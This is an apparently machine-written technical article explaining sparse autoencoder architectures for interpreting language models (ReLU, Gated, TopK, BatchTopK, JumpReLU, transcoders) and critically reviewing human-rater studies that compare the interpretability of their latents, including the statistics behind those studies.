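# Human-rated interpretability differences between sparse autoencoder architectures

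## What is being compared, and what do raters judge?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to interpret its internal activity. At a chosen point inside the model, each token of text (a word or part of a word) produces a long list of numbers, called the model's activation on that token. The SAE learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. One direction, together with its strength on each token, is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Researchers hope to understand each latent separately by looking at the text on which it is active and identifying what it responds to, such as Polish surnames.

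Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Many of these latents are far closer to having one meaning, which the field calls being "monosemantic".

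Since then, researchers have introduced several new SAE designs, including Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. These reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. Several groups have used human raters and language models to test whether the new designs' latents are also easier to understand, and have mostly found small differences or no difference they could establish. Interpreting these results requires knowing how much the designs differ and what raters are judging when they mark a latent as interpretable.

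### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for the activation on one token. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of latent activations $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary's directions. The quantity inside the brackets, $z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$, holds one "pre-activation" per latent, a raw score for how well the token matches it. The function $\sigma$ decides which scores count. Most of the architectures below differ in $\sigma$ and in the loss that goes with it, which has the general form

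$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on too much activation at once, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accurate reconstruction.

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 200 SAEs, treats 20 to 200 as the typical range.

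Reconstruction fidelity can be measured in several ways. One is the squared error, usually given as a share of the variance in the activations. Another is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Papers often report this as "loss recovered", a scale on which a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

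Sparsity trades off against fidelity, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without its L0, the average number of latents active per token. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that, on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, TopK and BatchTopK explained 0.681 and 0.680 of the variance with 32 latents per token, while JumpReLU explained 0.763 with about 100. Human ratings need the same caution, because they partly reflect sparsity when L0 varies between architectures.

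### The architectures

The original design uses the ReLU function with an L1 penalty:

$$f_i = \max(z_i, 0), \qquad S = \textstyle\sum_i f_i$$

Every latent with a positive score is active, and the loss penalizes total activation. Training must also keep the dictionary's directions at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match.

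Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two paths, each a linear function of $x$:

$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot \max(m_i, 0)$$

The gate score $g_i$ settles whether the latent is active, and $m_i$ settles how strongly.

Gao and colleagues took up TopK, an older idea that fixes the number of active latents outright:

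$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores on this token, otherwise } 0$$

There is no penalty to tune, since L0 simply equals $k$. BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools the quota over a batch of $B$ tokens:

$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i \text{ is among the } B \times k \text{ largest scores in the batch, otherwise } 0$$

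The number of latents used can then vary from token to token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the latents active on a token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

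It directly penalizes the number of active latents. This count does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so ordinary gradient training would get no signal from it. The paper instead estimates the gradient from the scores that land close to the threshold.

The rating literature also covers two related architectures, Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders. A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must a series of larger groups, each containing the previous one, up to the full dictionary. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but learns to predict the output of one of the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

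The L1 design now serves mainly as a baseline, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The large public collections of dictionaries use JumpReLU (for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models) or TopK (for Llama 3.1), and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for Qwen3. So practitioners today mostly choose between the newer designs.

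### One example through each rule

Take a toy dictionary of five latents and two tokens, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activations | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK over both tokens, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
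| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU keeps every score above zero, including the 0.2 that may well be noise. TopK and JumpReLU remove the weak scores and leave the rest at full size. They differ on token B, where nothing matches well. JumpReLU leaves all five latents off, while TopK must keep a fixed number and so keeps two weak ones. Gao and colleagues call this fixed number "likely suboptimal". When Bussmann and colleagues let the number vary across tokens, their BatchTopK dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

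A TopK latent can also switch off because another latent's score rises. If the third score on token A rises from 0.6 to 1.5, the second latent switches off, although its own score is still 1.1. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls this rank interference. It doesn't happen with ReLU or JumpReLU, which are applied to each latent separately. A person trying to explain a TopK latent may therefore find passages that fit the explanation perfectly but don't activate the latent, because other latents had higher scores.

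The last row of the table shows a ReLU encoder made as sparse as JumpReLU. To get there, it has to lower its biases until the weak scores fall below zero, which also reduces every remaining score by 0.5.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty produces a similar error even where there is no noise to remove. Suppose an SAE has one latent with activation $f$, the correct activation is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which equals 1 at the correct value $f = 1$ but reaches its minimum of 0.75 at $f = 1/2$, so training settles on an activation half the right size. The latent is still on, so L0 has not improved. For a correct activation $a$, the same calculation gives $a - \lambda/2$ (or zero, if that is negative), and this systematic underestimation is called shrinkage.

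In their paper on Gated sparse autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a ratio that is 1 when reconstructions are unbiased and below 1 when they are too small. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with about 28 latents active per token, the ratio was 0.88 for an L1 dictionary and 1.00 for a Gated dictionary.

A rater would hardly notice shrinkage, because subtracting a constant from a latent's activations preserves their order and the same passages still rank highest. If the newer architectures only corrected magnitudes, there would be little reason to expect different ratings.

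Gated and TopK dictionaries do more than correct shrinkage. Working on a one-layer model, the Gated team froze the directions of an L1 dictionary and retrained only the scale and offset of its activations. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated dictionary's advantage in fidelity, and the team inferred that the rest came from better encoder and decoder directions. Gao and colleagues re-optimised the sizes of the active latents in a trained ReLU dictionary, which also closed only part of the gap to TopK. The latents themselves therefore probably differ, and their ratings may differ too.

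### Gated and JumpReLU are the same encoder

*SAEBench* files Gated SAEs under changes to network structure and JumpReLU under changes to the activation function. The two encoders are nonetheless mathematically equivalent in the form people actually use. In that form the two paths of the Gated encoder share their weights, so that each latent's magnitude path looks along the same direction $w$ as its gate, rescaled by a positive number $\rho$. The gate is open when

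$$w \cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$$

and the magnitude score is $z = \rho\,(w \cdot x) + b_{mag}$. Multiply the gate condition by $\rho$, add $b_{mag}$ to both sides, and it becomes

$$z > b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$$

The right-hand side is a constant, $\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, the latent takes the value $z$ when $z > \theta$ and zero otherwise, which is the JumpReLU rule. With a negative $\theta$, the rule reduces to ReLU.

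Gated and JumpReLU SAEs differ in their training loss. Gated training puts an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores and adds an auxiliary term that penalises the error when those scores are used to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents and needs no auxiliary term. The two losses can produce different directions and thresholds, but a JumpReLU encoder can compute anything that a Gated encoder with tied weights can.

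BatchTopK belongs in the same family, since after training it runs as a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. TopK nearly fits too. Gao and colleagues substituted a fixed threshold in trained TopK dictionaries and found that reconstruction was just as good when the threshold left fewer latents active than the $k$ used in training, but worse when it left more.

Comparing "Gated" and "JumpReLU" latents means comparing two training recipes, so a small difference in ratings would not be surprising. The contrast is larger when either is compared with ReLU plus L1. Even then, raters are judging latents from one particular trained dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that retraining the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of the latents, and that few comparisons between architectures have rigorously accounted for this.

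### Why latents might become clearer, or less clear

The argument for clearer latents rests on weak activations. An appendix to the Gated paper illustrates it with a toy example in which a concept is present on half of all tokens. Where the concept is absent, the encoder's score is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because other directions overlap with this one. Where it is present, the score has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. With a cutoff at zero, the latent fires on half of the tokens that lack the concept, so a third of all its activations are false. Moving the cutoff to 1 lowers that share to about 14%, and the latent misses only about 2% of the real cases. With this cutoff, a ReLU encoder outputs 1 for a typical score of 2 because it subtracts the cutoff, while a JumpReLU encoder outputs 2.

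Someone looking at random activations of that latent would find it noticeably cleaner with the higher cutoff. Gao and colleagues make this argument for TopK, saying that its random examples are more monosemantic because it in effect sets small activations to zero. The Gated team was more reserved. They accepted that many of the weak activations in an L1 dictionary might be easily pruned after training, and called their effect on interpretability "unclear".

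There is also reason to expect no gain in interpretability, or even a loss, because sparsity is only a proxy for it, and an SAE can become sparser without becoming clearer. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

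Real dictionaries can show absorption, splitting and composition. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes an example of absorption, in which a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary has a latent for "Lily" alone. In splitting, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a latent for punctuation. In composition, "red" and "triangle" merge into "red triangle", because using one active latent instead of two increases sparsity.

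L1 training also encourages all of this, so the problem isn't specific to the newer architectures. But an architecture that is better at achieving a low L0 may get part of its advantage this way. (TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries also tend to contain somewhat more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens.) It is hard to predict how raters would judge the resulting latents. A rater who noticed the exception would rate a latent for "female names except Lily" below one for "female names". But a latent for commas is very easy to label, perhaps easier than the punctuation latent it replaced, so a dictionary's average rating could rise even as it lost general concepts.

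### What a rater does

The rater sees a dashboard, a page for a single latent that shows examples of text on which the latent is active and some summary statistics. In the Gated study, the latents came in random order, and the page did not reveal which SAE, layer or site in the model (such as the output of an attention layer) each latent came from. Raters looked for an explanation of the latent's behaviour, wrote it down if they found one, and then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable.

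In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the three answers and the short written explanation but asked whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) rated the latents themselves, blind, as interpretable, maybe or uninterpretable. There is no agreed standard for any of the terms used in these ratings.

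The studies also differ in which examples the raters weigh. The Gated raters were asked to explain the highest-activating examples in particular, and Dunefsky and colleagues looked only at those. A threshold acts on weak activations, so a judgment based on the top examples could miss most of its benefit. The JumpReLU raters saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, so weak, noisy activations could lower their ratings.

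Raters can answer "Yes" for a latent that tracks an idea across many contexts or for one that fires on a single word wherever it occurs. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded these two kinds separately. Raters can also answer "Yes" when the explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "the word stop" gets a high automated score. Human raters can make the same mistake because a page of activating examples shows little of the text on which the latent does not fire. The task also does not test whether the latent affects what the model does.

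To compare architectures, the Gated team scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, and averaged the differences. This assumes that the step from "No" to "Maybe" is equal to the step from "Maybe" to "Yes", although the raters did not say so.

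## Did blinded raters prefer Gated dictionaries to ReLU ones?

Blinded raters slightly preferred Gated dictionaries to ReLU ones, but the difference could be chance, and nearly all of it came from dictionaries trained on one part of the model. The comparison, against ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, comes from the human study in the April 2024 paper on Gated dictionaries by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

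### The design

The team randomly sampled latents from dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In each model, the dictionaries covered three sites: the attention layer outputs, the MLP layer outputs, and the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to). They covered five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, giving 15 combinations of site and layer for Pythia and 12 for Gemma.

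Five people rated the Pythia latents. Each judged one Gated and one ReLU latent for every combination, or 30 latents per person and 150 in all. Seven people rated 192 Gemma latents in the same way, with one person rating twice as many as each of the others. Only one person rated each latent, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

Because of a debugging issue, raters saw the Gemma attention latents separately from the rest and so knew which site they came from. This was the only lapse in the blinding, and it has little effect on the comparison between architectures because raters still didn't know which architecture each latent came from.

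The raters' expertise is a less obvious threat to the blinding. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that every rater was an author or a colleague with experience of interpreting SAE latents. Their sample dashboard includes a histogram of the latent's activations. An expert might have guessed the architecture from the histogram's shape, since a Gated latent with a positive threshold leaves a gap just above zero. Neither version of the paper reports asking the raters whether they could tell the architectures apart.

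### How the test works

The team scored "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" as 0, 1 and 2, then paired each Gated rating with a ReLU rating by the same person for the same model, site and layer. This gave 75 pairs for Pythia and 96 for Gemma, 171 in total. Subtracting within pairs cancels out the effects of strict raters and difficult layers. But the latents in a pair aren't matched by meaning, so one might respond to surnames and the other to semicolons, which leaves a lot of chance variation.

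The team then ran a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using John Pratt's rule for ties. Here is an example with eight invented pairs.

| Pair | ReLU | Gated | Difference | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Yes | +2 | 8 |
| 2 | Maybe | Yes | +1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | discarded |
| 4 | Yes | Maybe | −1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | No | Maybe | +1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 0 | discarded |
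| 7 | Maybe | Yes | +1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | No | No | 0 | discarded |

The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The three zeros take ranks 1 to 3. The four differences of one step take ranks 4 to 7, and since they are equal, each gets the average, 5.5. The two-step difference gets rank 8. Pratt's rule is to discard the zeros only now, after they have used up the lowest ranks. (Discarding them first would leave ranks of 2.5 and 5, and a two-step difference would count double. Under Pratt's rule it counts about one and a half times as much as a single step.)

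The ranks favouring Gated sum to 8 + 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 24.5, and the one favouring ReLU is 5.5. If the architectures were equally interpretable, each of the five remaining differences would be equally likely to favour either one, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Gated's total is 24.5 or more in five of these patterns, the one where every difference favours Gated and the four where only a single one-step difference favours ReLU. The p-value is therefore 5/32, or about .16. With eight pairs, even a mean difference of half a step, which is large on this scale, is unconvincing.

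To estimate the size of the effect, which the p-value does not give, the team averaged the differences, ties included, and calculated a 90% bootstrap interval for the mean. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of pairs from the real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean of each set. The interval is roughly the range that holds the middle 90% of those means. The team used a variant called BCa, which also adjusts for bias and skew.

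### The overall result

On a scale from 0 to 2, raters scored Gated latents an average of .13 higher than ReLU latents, with a 90% interval of 0 to .26 and a p-value of .060. A difference of .13 would result if about one latent in eight scored one point higher and the rest scored the same.

The Gated advantage was not significant in either model alone. The p-value was .15 for Pythia, with an interval from −.07 to .33, and .13 for Gemma, with an interval from −.04 to .29. Both intervals are centred near .13, so the estimated advantage is about the same size in both models. A direct test for a difference between the two gave p = .95.

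The p-value of .060 is fair if the team chose the direction of the test before seeing the results. It comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in one direction only and gives a p-value about half that of a two-sided test. In the conference version, however, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduce the test with the words "Since our central estimate for the mean difference in scores is positive". If they did choose the direction after seeing the estimate, the appropriate p-value is about .12.

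The conference version kept the main numbers but described them differently. In April, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they could not definitively call Gated latents more interpretable, but that the latents were "at least comparable". In the later version, they called the two kinds of latent "similarly interpretable" and, more strongly, wrote in the limitations section that the study "confirmed" that the two are comparable.

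The April wording fits the data better. An interval that starts at zero is decent evidence that Gated latents are no worse than ReLU ones, but weak evidence that the two are similar, because it also includes an advantage twice the estimate. A claim of similarity would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a preset margin, and the team did not run one.

In the Alignment Forum announcement, however, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called Gated latents "comparably or more interpretable" and gave a confidence interval of 0% to 13% for the increase. These percentages appear to come from dividing the interval of 0 to .26 by two, the length of the scale. The 13% is therefore the upper limit, and it matches the estimate of .13 only by coincidence.

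The conference version also has a probable error in a figure caption, which calls the interval from 0 to .26 a 95% interval. The main text, like the April version, calls it a 90% interval. The text is almost certainly right, because a 95% interval that just touched zero would correspond to a one-sided p-value near .025. The actual 95% interval would extend slightly below zero.

### The difference came from the MLP outputs

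In an appendix, Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the test for each site. The last column below shows their means converted into net steps on the rating scale, based on the 57 pairs from each site.

| Site | Mean difference | 90% interval | One-sided p | Net steps toward Gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP output | .40 | .18 to .63 | .003 | +23 |
| Attention output | .05 | −.16 to .26 | .47 | +3 |
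| Residual stream | −.07 | −.28 to .12 | .59 | −4 |

Outside the MLP outputs, Gated gained three steps and lost four across 114 pairs, a mean difference of almost exactly zero. The overall difference of .13 is the MLP result averaged with two sites where raters showed no preference.

The preference at the MLP outputs is sizeable, equivalent to two in five latents being rated one step higher. Testing three sites makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, and the simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by three. The result remains statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of .009, or .018 if the test is also made two-sided.

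The site breakdown was still a follow-up analysis, and the paper mentions no prior reason to expect an effect at this site in particular. The paper also breaks the ratings down by layer and by rater. The April version reports 24 p-values on the ratings, and multiplying .003 by 24 to correct for them gives .07. That correction is too harsh, since most of the 24 concern other questions, such as whether some layers are harder to interpret than others.

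The team's test of whether the Gated advantage differs between sites at all is a better guide. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the sites within matched groups and checks whether any of them tends to rank higher. It gave p = .047, which is much weaker evidence than .003 and would not remain significant after correcting for having also looked at layers and raters. The ratings support a Gated advantage at the MLP outputs more firmly than they support the claim that the advantage is larger there than at other sites.

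The small number of dictionaries also limits the result. The 57 MLP pairs come from only nine combinations of model and layer. If each combination supplied one dictionary per architecture, the result depends on nine Gated and nine ReLU dictionaries, and one badly trained ReLU dictionary would have lowered the scores given by every rater who drew from it.

Some ReLU dictionaries trained badly. At the MLP output of Gemma's layer 27, at most 1.7% of latents in the ReLU runs were alive (ever became active) at the end of training, compared with 3.5% to 6.1% in the Gated runs. But dead latents can't fully explain the preference for Gated dictionaries. The gap was far larger on the residual stream at the same layer, where at most 3% of ReLU latents were alive compared with roughly 30% of Gated ones, yet raters showed no preference for Gated on the residual stream as a whole.

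Better reconstruction doesn't explain the pattern either. The paper's results for layer 20 of Gemma allow a comparison at nearly equal L0. On the residual stream, with 28 latents active per token, loss recovered fell short of 100% by 2.9 percentage points for ReLU and 1.5 for Gated, a reduction of almost half. At the attention output, with about 15 active, the shortfall dropped from 24.2 points to 14.2, or by 41%. At the MLP output, with about 24 active, it dropped from 17.3 to 12.2, or by 30%. Raters preferred Gated only at the MLP output, where the proportional gain in fidelity was smallest. These results cover only one layer of one model, and they give no evidence that more accurate dictionaries are also clearer.

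### Layers and raters

The same appendix reports tests of whether the ratings, and the gap in ratings between Gated and ReLU dictionaries, varied by layer and by rater.

| Test | p for the ratings | p for the Gated–ReLU gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, any difference between layers | .57 | .05 |
| Pythia, steady trend across layers | .50 | .13 |
| Gemma, any difference between layers | .003 | .64 |
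| Gemma, steady trend across layers | .37 | .31 |
| Pythia, any difference between raters | .13 | .05 |
| Gemma, any difference between raters | .03 | .76 |
| Both models, any difference between raters | .01 | .71 |

In Gemma, some layers had clearly more interpretable latents than others, and some raters were more generous than others, but neither seems to have affected the gap between the architectures. Matching pairs on layer and rater was designed to control for such differences. In Pythia, the ratings were fairly even across layers and raters, but the gap between the architectures varied by layer and by rater, both at p = .05. With this many tests, two results at that level are weak evidence.

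Some people rated more Pythia latents and others more Gemma latents, so when the test combines the models, the differences between raters partly reflect which model each person saw more of. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still conclude that the labels have a "significant subjective component".

The value for the trend across Gemma's layers is .37 in the April version of the paper but .037 in the conference version. Both versions describe the differences between layers as "nonmonotone", which fits .37 better. The discrepancy affects only the claim about which layers are easier to interpret, not the comparison of architectures.

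### What else differed between the two arms

The dictionaries differed in more than their architecture. The ReLU dictionaries were 50% wider, with 196,608 latents against 131,072 at most sites, and 49,152 against 32,768 on Pythia's residual stream. The team chose this to equalise training compute, since a Gated training step costs up to 50% more. (A sentence in the appendix gives the widths the wrong way round. The results tables have them as here, and so does a comment by Neel Nanda, one of the authors, under the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.)

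Wider dictionaries generally reconstruct better, so the extra width makes the fidelity comparison conservative. They also tend to show more splitting, so the extra width could raise or lower the ratings.

Learning rates differed too. The Gated runs used .0003, while the ReLU runs on Pythia and Gemma used .001 or .00075 with a rescaled reconstruction loss. The team saw no noticeable difference between .001 and .00075 in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, and did not search further. They did not check whether the learning rate affected interpretability.

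The most serious unknown is how sparse the rated dictionaries were. For every site and layer, the team trained several dictionaries of each kind with different sparsity penalties, and neither version of the paper identifies which ones supplied the rated latents or gives their L0. At the MLP output of Gemma's layer 13, for example, L0 ranged from 1.4 to 610 in the ReLU dictionaries and from 36 to 767 in the Gated ones.

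If the team matched the dictionaries on L0, raters compared equally sparse dictionaries, and the Gated ones were more accurate. If the team matched them on fidelity, the Gated dictionaries would at many sites have had about half as many latents active per token. Raters might then have preferred them for being sparser, which an L1 penalty could also have achieved. Without the L0 figures, we can't attribute even the strong result at the MLP outputs to the Gated architecture alone.

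## What did human raters find for TopK, JumpReLU and later variants?

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate latents from TopK, JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries, and the three architectures received similar ratings. This study is better controlled than the Gated study, but it includes no ReLU dictionaries, so it can't show whether the newer architectures improved on the original design. The other human comparisons are smaller, and some of them only check whether a language model judges latents as people do.

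### TopK, JumpReLU and Gated on Gemma 2 9B

The study covered one language model, Gemma 2 9B, at the same three sites as before (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) after layers 9, 20 and 31. The team had trained dictionaries of every architecture at each of these nine places, at several levels of sparsity. For each architecture at each place, they picked the three dictionaries with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, giving 81 in total, or 27 per architecture. Each rater judged one latent from every dictionary, in random order, which produced 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture.

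In the Gated study, the dictionaries differed in width and may have differed in L0. Here, every dictionary had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens with the same learning rate and batch size, and the team chose dictionaries with similar L0. The L0 match is only approximate. An automated study in the same paper used 154 dictionaries for the 27 combinations of architecture, site and layer, so the team probably had five or six to choose from for each combination. They do not list the L0 of the ones they chose.

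It is also unclear which Gated dictionaries were used for the human ratings. The team trained some with the original loss and others with a loss that had a modified L1 penalty, and their description of the ratings does not specify which they used. The choice may matter because dead latents make a dictionary effectively narrower. About 40% of the latents trained with the original loss at layer 20 of the residual stream were dead, while TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had few dead latents.

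The team charted how often each architecture received "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", with a 95% interval around each share. For each interval, they treated the rating as a choice between that answer and any other, and took the middle 95% of the corresponding binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin). They concluded that the three architectures had similar rating distributions. They reported no test of the differences and no counts in the text.

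With 135 ratings per architecture, these intervals are wide, and overlap between them is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. For example, if raters had answered "Yes" for 90 JumpReLU latents and 74 TopK latents (invented numbers), the intervals would be 59% to 75% and 47% to 63%. These overlap, but a chi-squared test of the difference would give p = .046.

The same ratings would allow a more precise comparison. Each rater judged one latent from every dictionary, so the ratings form 135 groups of three in which the rater, site, layer and target L0 are the same and only the architecture varies. Comparing ratings within these groups, as the team did with pairs in the Gated study, would remove the variation between raters and between layers, which the binomial intervals include as noise.

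Rajamanoharan and colleagues also don't break the human ratings down by site, layer or L0. Each architecture received 45 ratings at the MLP outputs, where raters had preferred Gated to ReLU. That is too few for a precise estimate, but a breakdown could help show whether TopK and JumpReLU did as well there as Gated.

### What the missing ReLU arm leaves open

TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs all remove weak, noisy activations. If this makes latents clearer, raters should score the three similarly and score ReLU lower. The study found similar ratings for the three, but it could not test the more interesting prediction that ReLU would score lower.

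Gated and JumpReLU SAEs use the same type of encoder, so a difference was more likely for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active and can force weak ones to stay active. The raters saw weak activations as well as strong ones, so they might have noticed the forced activations, but any effect on their ratings was too small to stand out in the chart.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in their abstract that JumpReLU's improvement in reconstruction "does not come at the cost of interpretability". At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated and at least as faithfully as TopK, so equal ratings at equal L0 would support this claim. The human ratings support the slightly weaker claim that any loss of interpretability was too small to show up clearly in 135 ratings per architecture.

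The team lists using only one language model as a limitation. They add that their unpublished preliminary experiments with JumpReLU on the Pythia models gave very similar results, including for interpretability.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2, includes the same chart "for completeness" and labels it as a reproduction in the caption. The paper contains no new ratings, so its conclusion of "little discernible difference" between the architectures is not a replication, although it could easily be cited as one.

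### The earlier results cited as agreeing

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their human ratings as consistent with two earlier comparisons of TopK and Gated dictionaries, one in a June 2024 research update by Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic and the other in the TopK paper by Gao and colleagues.

Cunningham and Conerly compared TopK and Gated dictionaries with standard ones, a baseline the JumpReLU study lacks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Cunningham and Conerly's update as also finding that TopK and Gated latents are similarly interpretable. They add that, in the update, TopK's high-frequency latents, those active on a large share of tokens, tend to be less interpretable when the dictionary is not very sparse. They give no figures from the update and don't describe how Cunningham and Conerly judged interpretability, so their account doesn't establish how TopK or Gated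 compared with the standard dictionaries.

Anthropic asks readers to treat its research updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The June comparison does not seem to have settled the question for the people who made it. In the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a group including Cunningham and Conerly wrote that they were still unsure whether the new variants were a real improvement, because they had lacked a systematic way to evaluate interpretability. They then turned to automated tests.

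In the TopK paper, Gao and colleagues compared TopK with Gated on reconstruction error and the language model's loss, neither of which measures interpretability. They also compared the interpretability of TopK and ReLU latents, but used a program rather than human raters.

The program is an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which explains a latent as a set of short token patterns. It starts with a passage that activates the latent and cuts words from the beginning while the latent keeps at least half its original strength. For example, if a latent fires at the end of "please don't stop", the program might cut the passage down to "don't stop". It then replaces the remaining tokens with a blank, one at a time. If the latent still fires without "don't", that position becomes a wildcard; otherwise the word stays in the pattern. The program also checks whether the latent depends on where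 the phrase appears in the text.

Gao and colleagues built each explanation from up to 16 random activations of the latent and tested it on 16 others. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of equal width and similar L0, TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times ReLU's, but its precision was just over 0.9 times ReLU's.

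Gao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. This is reasonable because, if many of a latent's activations are noise, patterns built from one random sample will fail to predict another. The small loss of precision may come from rank interference, which can keep a TopK latent off on a passage that fits its pattern. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G can only express very simple patterns. A latent for an idea that people express in many different ways would therefore score badly in either architecture.

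This is the paper's most direct evidence that TopK made latents clearer than ReLU did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite it for the claim that TopK and Gated latents are similarly interpretable, which it does not address. Gao and colleagues also scored explanations written by a language model, with 400 latents per dictionary, but there they varied the dictionary's width and the number of active latents. When they browsed latents themselves, most of those for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even on random activations, but they found many of the random activations they looked at for GPT-4 not yet monosemantic enough. They did not separate these impressions by architecture.

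### Transcoders against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues ran a small blinded comparison of 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and reported the counts. Both dictionaries used ReLU with an L1 penalty and read the same MLP layer's input, so they differed mainly in what they were trained to output.

They shuffled the 100 latents and recorded every judgment before checking which dictionary the latents came from.

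| Judgment | Transcoder | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token | 6 | 16 |

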